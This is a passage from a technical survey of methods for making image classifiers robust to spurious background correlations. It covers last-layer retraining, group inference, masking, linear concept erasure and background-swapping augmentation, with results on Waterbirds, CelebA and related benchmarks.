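Pretraining was essential on the small Waterbirds dataset but added only 1 to 3 points on CelebA. Using labels in pretraining helped most on Waterbirds, perhaps because ImageNet has so many labeled birds. Differences of 2 or 3 points may not mean much, since a ResNet-50 with the same kind of pretraining scored 91% in the group DRO comparison.

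### Finding the minority images without labels

Balanced retraining requires someone to label backgrounds. Several methods avoid this by guessing which images belong to the minority groups, usually from the mistakes of a classifier that relies on the shortcut. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* found that retraining the head can work well even when group labels are used only to choose the settings.

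#### Automatic Feature Reweighting

Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023) proposed AFR in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*. AFR trains a network on 80% of the training images and retrains the head on the other 20%. The split is necessary because the network fits nearly all the images it trains on, including the exceptions, so its mistakes show up only on new images.

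Let p be the probability that the first network gives to an image's correct class. AFR weights the image in proportion to

exp(−γp) ÷ (number of held-out images in its class).

The setting γ controls how strongly the weights favour misclassified images. When γ is 4.4, an image with p = 0.05 gets about 52 times the weight of an image of the same class with p = 0.95. On Waterbirds, this weighting raised the two minority groups' combined weight from about 5% to 46%, close to the 50% they would have in a balanced set.

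The held-out fifth of Waterbirds contains only about 11 waterbirds on land, so the new head could easily overfit to them. To limit overfitting, AFR penalises the squared distance between the new head's weights and those of the old head. Qiu and colleagues still chose γ and the strength of this penalty using validation images with group labels.

#### Project-Probe-Aggregate

A classifier that relies more heavily on the background makes more informative mistakes. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, create one deliberately from CLIP's frozen embeddings. Their method, PPA, has three steps:

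1. **Project.** Embed a phrase such as "a photo of a waterbird" for each class, remove those directions from the image embeddings, and fit a head to what remains. Flag the training images that this head misclassifies.
2. **Probe.** Divide each class into flagged and unflagged images, and fit a second head that predicts these guessed groups from the full embeddings. Correct for group size by adding a multiple of the logarithm of each group's share to its score during training.
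3. **Aggregate.** Add the weights of the two groups in each class, which gives an ordinary head with one score per class.

With a CLIP ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, the first step found 80.4% of the worst group, waterbirds on land, which matches 45 of its 56 images. Of the images flagged, 44.3% belonged to that group. Just Train Twice (JTT), an older method that flags the mistakes of an ordinary classifier, found 78.6% of the group, but only 24.1% of the images it flagged belonged to it. Some of the other flagged images may be landbirds on water, which are also useful minority images.

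The table shows the worst-group accuracy of this encoder with different parts of the method:

| Version | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Plain linear probe | 7.9% | 11.9% |
| PPA without the correction for group size | 54.4% | 29.4% |
| PPA without the projection | 81.6% | 70.0% |
| Full PPA | 84.3% | 91.1% |
| True groups instead of guessed ones | 86.8% | 91.5% |

Guessing the groups lowered the score by only 2.5 points on Waterbirds and 0.4 on CelebA. On both datasets, the correction for group size mattered more than the projection. With the larger CLIP ViT-L/14, PPA raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 65.9% to 87.2%, slightly below the 89.7% that Zhu and colleagues report for DFR with true group labels. AFR reached 73.4% with the same encoder. Both PPA and AFR used group labels in the validation set to choose a model on these benchmarks.

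#### ShortcutProbe

*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) removes that last requirement by choosing settings according to accuracy on the worst-performing class. The method looks for features shared by images of different classes that the classifier gives the same label. If the classifier labels both a gull over water and a woodpecker over water as waterbirds, the shared feature is probably the water.

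ShortcutProbe searches for a small set of directions in the embedding that captures shortcut features. It projects each embedding onto those directions and adjusts the directions until the old head gives the same answer from the projection alone as from the full embedding. It then trains a new head to do well on the full embeddings and badly on the projections. It never assigns an image to a minority group, so it has no recall or precision to compare with PPA's.

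Zheng and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 networks on half of each validation set. The table shows worst-group accuracy, including on CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset with groups based on diagnosis, race and gender:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 80.3% | 45.6% | 22.0% |
| Head retrained using class labels only | 90.3% | 72.2% | 72.7% |
| AFR | 88.7% | 77.8% | 72.4% |
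| ShortcutProbe | 90.8% | 83.4% | 75.0% |

The paper calls the second method DFR, but the method uses class labels in place of group labels, so its 90.3% isn't comparable with the 92.9% from Kirichenko and colleagues. It does so well on Waterbirds because the validation set already splits each class evenly between land and water backgrounds. Any method that retrains the head on these images therefore trains on balanced backgrounds without having to identify the minority-group images.

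CelebA is a better test because its validation set is about as unbalanced as its training set. ShortcutProbe beat the class-label method there by 11 points. But some of its benefit may not come from finding the shortcut, since randomly chosen directions also gave some improvement on CheXpert.

### How many labelled images are enough?

These experiments suggest that tens to a few hundred images per group can be enough, though they don't establish a minimum. Balanced retraining reached 90.2% on Waterbirds with 56 images per group and 92.9% with 133. On CelebA it reached 88.3% with 182 per group. Tuning for the 56-image result also used the labelled validation set, so the total number of labels was higher. Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed only 64 carefully paired images to train a robust hair-colour classifier, but they fine-tuned all of CLIP.

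Finding the images can take more work than labelling the ones used in the balanced set. In data like the Waterbirds training set, a developer would need to check about 11,400 random images to find 133 waterbirds on land. If class labels are already available, checking only the waterbirds cuts this to about 2,600. Checking only the images that PPA flags would cut it to about 300 at the precision above, but would miss the minority images that the biased head classifies correctly.

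With only ten or twenty minority images, a frozen encoder is safer because it can't memorise them. The developer can set the penalty by cross-validation, repeatedly holding out a few of the images and fitting the head to the rest. It may also be better to keep all the majority images and correct for group size, as PPA does, than to discard nearly all of them to match the smallest group. With the CLIP ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, PPA reached 86.8% with true group labels, compared with 73.2% for DFR.

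If object masks are available, the developer can also create more minority images by pasting objects onto random backgrounds, as in the ImageNet-9 experiment. The developer should still keep some real minority images for testing.

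## Removing background information from the image or the embedding

Balanced retraining changes only the head, so the embedding still contains background information. A developer can instead try to remove this information by masking the background before encoding the image or by changing the embedding afterwards.

### Masking and cropping

Masking works well on Waterbirds when the masks are accurate. Kirichenko and colleagues trained and tested a network on images of birds on a plain grey background, and its worst-group accuracy was 95.5%. Cropping needs only a box around the object, but the box still contains some background. In Beery and colleagues' camera-trap test, cropping roughly halved the error rate at new locations.

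Waterbirds comes with masks, but for most photographs software has to find the object. Zawish and Davy (2026), in *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, tested an automatic method on eight datasets. They used zero-shot classification, which picks the class whose text description has the embedding most similar to the image's, without training on the task. Their method has four steps:

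1. Run the image through CLIP and sort its 256 patches into three clusters according to their embeddings.
2. Choose one cluster as the object.
3. Black out everything else.
4. Run the masked image through CLIP again, keeping only half of the patches to save computation.

The table shows worst-group accuracy on seven of the datasets. On the eighth, it was zero with and without masking.

| Dataset | Whole image | Masked image |
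|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 50.8% | 67.3% |
| UrbanCars | 22.8% | 40.3% |
| CelebA | 79.6% | 64.7% |
| MetaShifts (animals in 11 kinds of scene) | 86.7% | 52.2% |
| ImageNet-9 | 87.5% | 26.3% |
| Oxford Pets (breeds of cat and dog) | 52.6% | 0.0% |
| Caltech101 (101 kinds of object) | 22.2% | 0.0% |

Zawish and Davy also tested masking without dropping patches on three datasets, and found that masking caused most of the change. Worst-group accuracy without patch dropping was 66.5% on Waterbirds, 39.3% on UrbanCars and 65.2% on CelebA.

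The gain on UrbanCars means little because average accuracy was close to the 50% that guessing between the two classes would give in every group. It was 51.2% before masking and 54.6% after. The gain on Waterbirds is more convincing because average accuracy was well above 50%, rising from 77.8% to 80.3%.

Masking can't remove the shortcut in CelebA, because the spurious feature is part of the person, and a poor mask may cut away the hair that the classifier needs. Poor masks probably also explain much of the damage on ImageNet-9. When Kirichenko and colleagues tested a classifier on ImageNet-9 objects alone, cut out with better masks, it classified 92% of them correctly.

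Step 2 is the weak point. On datasets where Zawish and Davy expected the background to be the shortcut, they chose the cluster that was less similar to a general description such as "a photo of a bird". On datasets like CelebA, they chose the more similar cluster. They argue that background patches can match the class description better than the object because captions often pair certain objects with certain scenes.

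They turn this idea into a test for deciding when to mask. They subtract the object patches' average similarity to the description from the background patches' average, and mask if the result is positive. The sign correctly predicted the effect of masking on seven of the eight datasets, counting the one where accuracy stayed at zero as a success. But if the "object" is by definition the less similar cluster, the result will nearly always be positive. The test also matched the researchers' expectations on all eight datasets, including MetaShifts, where both were wrong. Its record is therefore weak evidence that a developer could predict the effect on a new dataset.

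A safer approach is to inspect a sample of the masks, then mask the training images too, so that the head trains on the same kind of image it will receive in use. Masking also takes time. Even with a faster version of the clustering step, Zawish and Davy's method took about 27.5 milliseconds per image, compared with 15.7 for CLIP alone.

### Projecting out a direction

Removal inside the embedding needs no mask for new images. Suppose that v is a vector of length 1 pointing from "land" to "water" in the embedding space. The dot product v·z measures how far an embedding z extends in that direction. Subtracting that part gives

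z′ = z − (v·z)v.

Since v·v = 1, the new embedding has v·z′ = 0, whatever the background was.

The difficulty is that v may overlap with the direction that distinguishes the birds. For example, in a two-dimensional embedding, let the bird direction be b = (1, 0) and the background direction be v = (0.6, 0.8), so their overlap is b·v = 0.6. A waterbird contributes b to the embedding and a landbird contributes −b, while a water background contributes v and a land background contributes −v.

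| Picture | z | v·z | z′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | (0.64, −0.48) |
| Waterbird on land | (0.4, −0.8) | −0.4 | (0.64, −0.48) |
| Landbird on water | (−0.4, 0.8) | 0.4 | (−0.64, 0.48) |
| Landbird on land | (−1.6, −0.8) | −1.6 | (−0.64, 0.48) |

The projection removes the background completely, since each bird now has the same embedding on land and water. But it also shortens the bird's contribution from length 1 to 0.8. An overlap of c leaves a length of √(1 − c²), so an overlap of 0.9 would leave only 0.44.

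This matters because real embeddings are noisy. If the noise is equally large in every direction, d in the earlier calculation falls from 2 to 1.6, and the error rate with balanced groups rises from 2.3% to 5.5%.

For a linear head, projecting the background direction v out of the embeddings is equivalent to requiring the head's weights to be perpendicular to v. Any linear head that completely ignores v therefore incurs the same loss. Balanced retraining is more flexible because the head can keep some weight on v if that helps identify birds.

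### Estimating the direction from labels or pairs

A developer with background labels can estimate the background direction by subtracting the average embedding of the land images from that of the water images and scaling the result to length 1. Doing this on biased training images gives the wrong direction, even if bird and background don't overlap in the embedding.

Suppose the bird and background directions are at right angles, the classes are equally common, and the correlation strength is 95%. Code waterbirds and water as +1, and landbirds and land as −1. The images over water then have an average bird value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 and a background value of 1. Over land, both signs are reversed. The difference between the averages is (1.8, 2), which is almost as much bird as background. Removing that direction leaves one number, proportional to

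bird − 0.9 × background.

This number is 0.1 for a waterbird on water and −0.1 for a landbird on land, so the two common kinds of picture are almost impossible to tell apart. It is 1.9 for a waterbird on land and −1.9 for a landbird on water, so the background still affects the result, but now in the opposite direction.

The remedy is to compute the difference between backgrounds separately for each class and average the two results, or to balance the groups first. Either method recovers the true background direction in this example, but requires some minority images.

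The developer can also avoid the problem with paired images, made by pasting the same bird onto land and onto water. Subtracting one image's embedding from the other's largely cancels the bird's contribution. The developer can then average the differences over many birds, scale the average to length 1, and use it as v.

### Estimating the direction from text

An image-text encoder such as CLIP can supply a direction without any labelled images. In RoboShot, the version described in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, Adila, Shin and colleagues (2023) prompt a language model for the spurious differences between waterbirds and landbirds, which might return "water background" and "land background". The direction v is the difference between the text embeddings of these two phrases, scaled to length 1.

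RoboShot also prompts a language model for the true differences between the classes, such as beak length. It projects the spurious directions out of the embedding, then doubles the embedding's component along each useful direction.

Adila and colleagues give an example in which v, the estimated background direction, is slightly wrong. An image of a landbird on water has the embedding 0.7 water + 0.3 landbird, and v is proportional to 0.9 water + 0.1 landbird. Projecting out v changes the water part from 0.7 to −0.02 and shrinks the landbird part from 0.3 to 0.22. The classifier's prediction changes from waterbird to landbird because nearly all of the water part is gone and most of the landbird part remains.

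The results on Waterbirds were mixed:

| Encoder | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 27.9% | 54.4% | 80.7% | 82.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 27.3% | 45.2% | 88.7% | 79.9% |
| AltCLIP | 35.8% | 54.8% | 90.1% | 78.5% |
| ALIGN | 50.3% | 41.0% | 72.0% | 50.9% |

AltCLIP is CLIP with a different text encoder, and ALIGN is an image-text encoder from Google. RoboShot reduced both accuracies for ALIGN, and a developer with no labelled images could not have noticed the drop.

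Removal alone raised worst-group accuracy to 50.4% for the smaller CLIP model and 35.8% for the larger one. Strengthening the useful directions alone added less than 3 points for either model. The 54.4% came from using ChatGPT's answers, while using answers from three weaker language models resulted in between 32.4% and 39.9%.

Zaazou and Thomas found smaller gains with other encoders. RoboShot raised worst-group accuracy from 51.3% to 58.0% for CLIP ViT-B/16 and from 50.9% to 54.8% for SigLIP 2. Plain linear probes on the same encoders reached 61.6% and 67.4%, and balanced retraining reached 91.3% and 92.2%. Text directions are therefore most useful when there are no labelled images.

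Adila and colleagues describe a related method by Chuang and colleagues, *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023), which changes the embeddings of the class descriptions instead of the images. A person has to specify the unwanted concepts. For a single direction, the two approaches are nearly the same, because

(z − (v·z)v)·c = z·(c − (v·c)v),

where c is the embedding of a class description. The scores differ only if the developer rescales the class embeddings afterwards. Changing the descriptions is cheaper, since there are only a few of them.

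### Linear concept erasure

*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can detect the background from the embeddings if and only if the average embedding is the same for every background. The loss functions used to train linear classifiers are convex, so replacing each embedding with the average for its background can't increase a classifier's average loss. If those averages are equal, the classifier gives every image the same score after the replacement, so on the original embeddings it can do no better than giving every image the same score.

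Many linear transformations make the averages equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that moves the embeddings least, measured by mean squared distance. Let δ be the difference between the average embeddings over water and over land, m the overall average, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the embedding's numbers vary together. For two backgrounds, and if Σ has an inverse, the formula is

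z′ = z − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(z − m) ÷ δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ.

The fraction is a linear estimate of how much "water" the embedding contains, and LEACE subtracts that multiple of δ. Plain projection also subtracts a multiple of δ, but it ignores correlations between the embedding's dimensions when it estimates the multiple. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the two methods give the same result when the embeddings have a mean of zero and their dimensions are uncorrelated with equal variance.

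#### The conflict with a correlated class

LEACE uses background labels but not class labels, so on biased images it has the problem described above. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that every method with the same goal does. Suppose the background made no difference to the average embedding within either class. With a correlation of 95%, the averages would then be

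- over water: 0.95 × waterbird average + 0.05 × landbird average
- over land: 0.05 × waterbird average + 0.95 × landbird average.

These averages are equal only if waterbirds and landbirds have the same average embedding, in which case a linear head can't separate the two classes. An eraser that equalises the overall averages must therefore either remove the linear information about the class or leave some background information within at least one class.

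He and colleagues propose a version of LEACE called TC-LEACE, which removes the differences between backgrounds within each class. It needs class and background labels to fit, but not to process new images. With two classes and two backgrounds, it removes at most two directions.

The researchers tested both methods on 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA and on chest X-rays. For the X-rays, the task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to remove was the chest drain. The lung had collapsed in 88% of the images with a drain and 11% of those without. After LEACE, a classifier could still detect drains among patients with the same diagnosis. TC-LEACE recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers of the diagnosis had lost with LEACE, and it left drains about as hard to detect within each diagnosis as LEACE did. The researchers measured AUC rather than worst-group accuracy because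 they aimed to protect patients' privacy.

#### Preserving information about the class

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLICE, another modification of LEACE. SPLICE also makes the average embedding the same across backgrounds, but keeps the embedding's covariance with the class label unchanged.

The choice of projection may make no difference for a linear probe. They prove that if the developer fits a new head without penalising its weights, all projections that remove the same direction lead to the same predictions, provided the loss has a unique minimum. SPLICE and LEACE remove the same direction, so the choice between them matters only if the developer keeps the old head or penalises the new one's weights.

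With a penalty, SPLICE had better worst-group accuracy than LEACE on two text datasets when the correlation was strong. The tasks were to recognise professors' biographies without using gender and toxic comments without using the language. The only test on images showed how the method changes the pixels of CelebA portraits, so its value for background shortcuts is still uncertain. It is also subject to the conflict that He and colleagues describe, because it still equalises the averages over the whole dataset.

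### Separating bird and background in pretrained embeddings

Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the removal of background information with frozen encoders in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*. They used Waterbirds and three encoders: a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a RegNetY pretrained with SWAG and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, and DINOv2 ViT-B/14. Removing the background information was difficult even with a background label and a bird mask for every training image.

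Their simplest approach was to discard individual numbers in the embedding. They used integrated gradients to estimate how strongly each pixel influenced each number. They then compared the average influence of bird pixels with that of background pixels, kept the numbers that depended most on the bird, and fitted a linear head without a weight penalty.

Keeping 100 of the 2,048 numbers in the ResNet-50's embedding raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7%. Keeping 350 of the RegNetY's 7,392 raised it from 83.5% to 88.0%. Keeping 100 of DINOv2's 768 lowered it from 88.5% to 79.8%, and keeping 700 made no difference. DINOv2's embedding seems to have few numbers that depend mainly on the bird or mainly on the background.

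Randomly rotating the embeddings before selecting the numbers reduced or removed the benefit for the two convolutional networks. Rotation keeps all the information but mixes the numbers together, so these networks must have encoded bird and background partly in different numbers.

#### A linear autoencoder

If bird and background are mixed linearly, another linear transformation should be able to separate them. Darbinyan and colleagues trained a linear encoder to divide each embedding into three parts: one for the class, one for the background and one for everything else. A linear decoder then reconstructed the original embedding from all three. They minimised

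class loss + background loss + 10 × reconstruction error + 50 × dependence between the class and background parts.

The first two terms make each part predict its own label. The third preserves the remaining information, and the last penalises background information in the class part. The researchers repeated minority images until all four groups were equally common, because otherwise the last term would penalise the natural correlation between class and background. This training needs background labels but no masks.

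The table shows worst-group accuracy for linear heads fitted to different versions of the embeddings:

| Head fitted to | ResNet-50 | RegNetY | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full embedding | 60.2% | 83.5% | 88.5% |
| Class part | 78.7% | 87.4% | 93.5% |
| 20 main components of the class part | 81.7% | 90.4% | 94.0% |
| Full embedding, with balanced backgrounds | 82.9% | 94.1% | 94.6% |

The third row uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the embeddings vary most. PCA helped when applied after the separation, probably because the encoder had already shrunk the background directions. On the original embeddings, it lowered worst-group accuracy for all three encoders, to 51.3%, 74.6% and 80.6%.

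The last row comes from heads fitted to part of the balanced test set. Darbinyan and colleagues call it an upper bound, but they note that other ways of training a linear head can do better. Balanced retraining, for example, reached about 88% with a frozen ResNet-50 in the experiments described earlier.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from removing the background. The autoencoder was trained to predict the class on balanced groups, which is close to balanced retraining. Fitting an ordinary head to the same repeated images would show what the separation adds. For DINOv2, Octadion and colleagues reached 94.9% with balanced retraining, slightly more than the autoencoder's best result.

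### Can a background simply be subtracted?

Subtracting a background would be easy if the embedding of a scene were just the sum of an object embedding and a background embedding. The comparison by Zaazou and Thomas described earlier tests this. For an object a, a background b and the picture ab that combines them, their additivity score is

S = cos(z_ab, z_a + z_b),

where all three embeddings have length 1. The averages were 0.91 for SigLIP 2, 0.82 for CLIP and 0.66 for DINOv2.

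Even an S of 0.91 leaves a substantial error. The component of the scene's embedding perpendicular to the sum has length √(1 − S²), which is 0.41 for SigLIP 2, 0.57 for CLIP and 0.75 for DINOv2. The embeddings of two similar birds may differ by less than that.

A score can also be high because the encoder gives all images similar embeddings. Zaazou and Thomas note that the embeddings of natural images occupy a narrow cone in models of this kind. If every pair of embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.7, the score would be 0.76 even for an object and a background that had nothing to do with the scene. A developer should therefore compare the score with the score for mismatched pictures before relying on it.

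High additivity suggests that changing the background from land to water shifts the embeddings of different birds in a similar way, so one direction estimated from pairs could work for many birds. If additivity is low, the shift may depend more on the bird. Subtraction also requires an embedding of the background alone, which for a real photograph means removing the object and filling the gap. Zaazou and Thomas use additivity to retrain the encoder rather than subtract the background.

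However, a linear head can work without additivity if some weighted sum of the embedding's numbers separates the birds on both backgrounds. DINOv2 has the lowest score of these three encoders, yet linear heads on its embeddings had the best results in Darbinyan and colleagues' experiments.

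## When every training image has the expected background

Nearly all the remedies so far need at least a few minority images, either to fit the head or to find the background direction, but sometimes there are none. A developer might have photographs of cows from one country and camels from another, with every cow on grass and every camel on sand. The correlation strength is then 100%, which differs in kind from 95% or even 99%, where some minority images remain.

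### One set of labels, two possible tasks

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a thought experiment in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*. Suppose that a training set for a bird classifier contains only waterbirds on water, labelled 0, and landbirds on land, labelled 1. Someone training a classifier to tell water from land could give the same pictures the same labels. A training method that uses only the pictures and labels will therefore produce the same classifier for both tasks, and that classifier must be wrong for one of them when a waterbird appears on land.

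Reweighting the images can't help when the bird and background always match. Let b be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let g be +1 for water and −1 for land. Suppose the head's score is Bb + Gg, where B and G measure how much it relies on the bird and the background. In training, b always equals g, so the score is (B + G)b, and the loss on every image depends only on the sum B + G, however heavily the developer weights that image. For a bird on the unexpected background, g = −b, so the score is (B − G)b. This has the right sign only if B is larger than G, and nothing in the labels favours a larger B.

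The encoder then strongly affects how much the head relies on the background. Suppose the bird and the background move the embedding in perpendicular directions. Among all heads with the same B + G, the one with the smallest weights divides that sum in proportion to the squares of the distances moved. If the background moves the embedding 1.5 times as far as the bird does, G is 2.25 times B, and the head mislabels every bird on the unexpected background. To change this, the developer needs a different embedding or different images, and getting either requires information from outside the training set.

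### How far accuracy falls

Zaazou and Thomas fitted linear probes to versions of Waterbirds with correlations of 95% and 100%. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with and without its 240 minority images. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent:

| Classifier | 95% correlation | 100% correlation |
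|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 61.6 | 24.5 |
| Linear probe, SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | 67.4 | 21.9 |
| Linear probe, CLIP ConvNeXt | 57.1 | 31.3 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 74.9 | 33.4 |
| ResNet-50, group DRO | 82.2 | 27.6 |
| ResNet-50, AFR | 78.6 | 22.2 |
| ResNet-50, balanced retraining (DFR) | 90.7 | 15.1 |

At 100% correlation, all these classifiers are less accurate on their worst group than random guessing, which would give 50%. The first two probes had average accuracies of 62.4% and 63.2%. Half of the test birds appear on the unexpected background, and the probes got only about a quarter of those right if they got nearly all the others right.

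Balanced retraining went from the best method to the worst. Without minority images, it and group DRO can only balance the two classes, which leaves the background as predictive as before. Liu and colleagues found a smaller drop in accuracy, to 46.4% for standard training, 48.2% for balanced retraining and 56.5% for group DRO, but each method still did much worse than when 95% of training images had the expected background.

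### A word, or some unlabelled photographs

The outside information can be a single word. Liu and colleagues use "bird". It applies to every training image, so it doesn't reveal the class, but it does indicate what kind of thing the labels describe. Their method, SupER, uses CLIP to make a heat map of the pixels that match "bird", then trains an encoder whose embedding has a bird part and a remainder, each with its own classifier. An extra loss term pushes the bird part's classifier to rely on the pixels that CLIP highlights, and the other classifier to rely on the rest. Only the bird part's classifier makes the final predictions.

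SupER reached a worst-group accuracy of 79.7% on Waterbirds at 100% correlation. A network trained and tested on birds with the backgrounds removed reached 83.0%, which suggests that little of the shortcut was left. However, 83.0% isn't a firm upper limit, since Kirichenko and colleagues got 95.5% in a similar test. Word choice also affected accuracy on Spawrious, where replacing "dog" with "animal" lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 4.8 points.

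Another source is unlabelled photographs from the place where the classifier will work, if some of them show the missing combinations. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) trains several heads that all fit the labelled images but disagree on the unlabelled ones. Ideally, one head relies on the bird and another on the background, and a person can choose between them by labelling a few of the images they disagree on.

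Whether the method finds the true rule depends on the mix of unlabelled images. In a simple two-dimensional task, *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) found that the method recovered both rules when the unlabelled data were balanced, but missed the true rule when the correlation in the unlabelled data was the reverse of that in training.

Object masks are more direct because they mark the pixels that each label refers to. A developer can use them to retrain the encoder or to make new training images.

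### Background-invariant Anchor Pre-training

Background-invariant Anchor Pre-training (BAP), the method that Zaazou and Thomas propose, teaches the encoder to ignore backgrounds before anyone fits a head to the biased images. It has four steps:

1. Cut out an object and paste it onto 10 random scenes.
2. Run these composites through the original encoder, average the embeddings and scale the result to length 1. This vector is the object's anchor.
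3. Paste the object onto new random scenes, and train the encoder to map every composite to the anchor. The loss is 1 − cos(embedding, anchor).
4. Freeze the retrained encoder and fit an ordinary head to the biased training images.

The Waterbirds experiment used about 5,000 bird cutouts from CUB and 50 kinds of scenes. The cutouts exclude every bird in the validation and test sets, so they show essentially the same birds as the training set.

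Step 2 relies on the high additivity scores of CLIP and SigLIP 2. If an embedding is roughly an object part plus a background part, averaging over K scenes keeps the object part and blends the backgrounds into something close to an average scene, which is the same for every class. The remaining variance from individual backgrounds shrinks in proportion to 1/K.

Averaging over more scenes helps, but most of the benefit must come from step 3, which requires composites with different backgrounds to end up at the same point. Worst-group accuracy was already 87.1% with a single scene per anchor, and it rose to 91.8% with eight scenes and 92.1% with sixteen.

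The anchors matter more for preserving what the encoder has already learned. Zaazou and Thomas replaced them with two random vectors at right angles, one for all waterbirds and one for all landbirds. Worst-group accuracy was still 90.2% on Waterbirds, but only 11.7% and 7.1% on real photographs of other pairs of birds.

#### Results and the control

The composites in step 3 show waterbirds on land, so the encoder does see the combination that the training set lacks. To test whether this alone explains the gain, Zaazou and Thomas trained a control on the same composites with the same amount of computation. The control learned to classify the composites from their labels by standard training, and then received a new head fitted to the biased images, as in step 4. The table shows worst-group accuracy:

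| Encoder and correlation | Original encoder | Control | BAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 95% | 61.6% | 82.7% | 92.1% |
| CLIP, 100% | 24.5% | 71.4% | 91.8% |
| SigLIP 2, 95% | 67.4% | 88.3% | 93.2% |
| SigLIP 2, 100% | 21.9% | 76.8% | 92.7% |

BAP performed almost equally well with or without minority images in the training set. When every training image has the expected background, the composites alone account for most of the improvement, and the anchors add another 16 to 20 points.

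The new head probably explains why the control does worse. Zaazou and Thomas measured how far a change of background moves the embedding, and their index was 30.4 for the original CLIP, 9.8 for the control and 2.2 for BAP. The control's embeddings therefore still contain background information, which a head can use if it is fitted to images in which background and class are perfectly correlated. A developer who kept the head trained on the composites might do much better than the control did.

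BAP's advantage also depends on the encoder, ranging from 4 to 28 points across four sets of CLIP weights with the same design. The control scored between 63.6% and 87.4%, while BAP scored between 91.1% and 92.2%.

#### Real photographs

Images of birds pasted onto scenes are an easy test for an encoder trained on pasted birds, so Zaazou and Thomas used the real animal photographs in CounterAnimal. They fitted heads to distinguish two pairs of similar birds, including ptarmigans and prairie chickens. During training, each kind of bird appeared in only one setting. BAP raised worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points over the original encoders.

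They also trained an encoder on vehicles cut out of COCO, a large collection of photographs with object masks, and tested it on NICO++. In one task, all the training cars were on grass and all the trucks were on water. Worst-group accuracy was 30 points higher than with the original CLIP encoder, even though the cutouts included no trucks. BAP can therefore work for objects related to those in the cutouts, and one encoder can be used for several tasks. But this encoder needed about 80,000 cutouts, far more than the one for birds.

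#### Fewer objects and worse masks

For birds, 50 cutouts were enough to come within 3% of the full result if each appeared on at least 16 scenes in step 3. With only two scenes per bird, it took about 500 cutouts to reach 90% of the peak worst-group accuracy.

The masks can be rough too. In runs with CLIP at 100% correlation, accurate masks gave 91.6%. Masks with a 15-pixel margin of the old background gave 89.9%, and masks so tight that they cut off beaks and tails gave 90.5%. Plain boxes around the birds gave 82.5%, still far above the original encoder's 24.5%.

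#### Limits

BAP destroys much of the encoder's ability to recognise scenes. CLIP's accuracy fell from 81% to 1% on pictures of oceans and from 93% to 0% on pictures of classrooms. This makes BAP unsuitable for tasks where the setting is legitimate evidence. Like masking, BAP can't remove the shortcut in CelebA.

The retrained encoder has to stay frozen. When Zaazou and Thomas fine-tuned it on the biased images, worst-group accuracy dropped sharply.

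### Automated Background Swapping

Automated Background Swapping (AutoBackSwap), which Roder and Schweighofer introduced in June 2026, changes the training images and then trains an ordinary classifier on them. It needs masks for only a few images, because a small network learns to produce the rest.

For Waterbirds, one person labelled 287 training images by marking which squares of a 16 × 16 grid contained part of the bird. This took just over four hours, less than a minute per image. The small network learned from these labels to find the bird in every training image. Roder and Schweighofer apply a strict threshold to its output to cut out the bird with as little background as possible, and a generous one to remove the bird from the background as completely as possible. An image generator then fills the hole.

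During training, the program rotates, resizes and shifts each bird and pastes it onto a random background. To choose the background, it picks a class at random and then an image from that class, so nobody has to label backgrounds. At 100% correlation, this puts about half the birds on the unexpected background. The trained classifier takes ordinary photographs and needs no masks.

A ResNet-50 trained this way without any minority images reached 92.2% worst-group accuracy and 95.1% average accuracy. Adding the 240 minority images raised worst-group accuracy only to 93.0%. With a vision transformer, worst-group accuracy without minority images was 89.8%.

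The strongest competing method came from *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (Chang, Adam and Goldenberg, 2021). It trains the classifier on images with altered backgrounds and on images with the object removed, which the classifier learns not to assign to the object's class. It reached 79.1% with the ResNet-50 and 45.5% with the transformer, even though it used an exact mask for every training image.

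AutoBackSwap's high score supports the suspicion about BAP's control. Both use standard training on birds with swapped backgrounds, but AutoBackSwap keeps the resulting head, while the control fits a new one to the biased images. Because the networks and composites also differ, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the head, and the scores don't show whether BAP or AutoBackSwap is the better method.

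Roder and Schweighofer tuned every method on the version of Waterbirds with minority groups, then reused those settings on the version without them. A developer who has no minority images can't tune this way. Zaazou and Thomas mostly used standard settings for BAP and report that it isn't very sensitive to them.

#### What the method depends on

How well the holes were filled made little difference. Filling them with the average colour of the remaining background instead of the image generator's output lowered worst-group accuracy by only about 2 points.

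Missing parts of the bird harmed AutoBackSwap much more than including some extra background did. BAP was about equally tolerant of both errors. One possible reason is that AutoBackSwap takes its backgrounds from the training photographs, so a wing left in the water reveals the class that the background came from. BAP uses separate scenes without birds.

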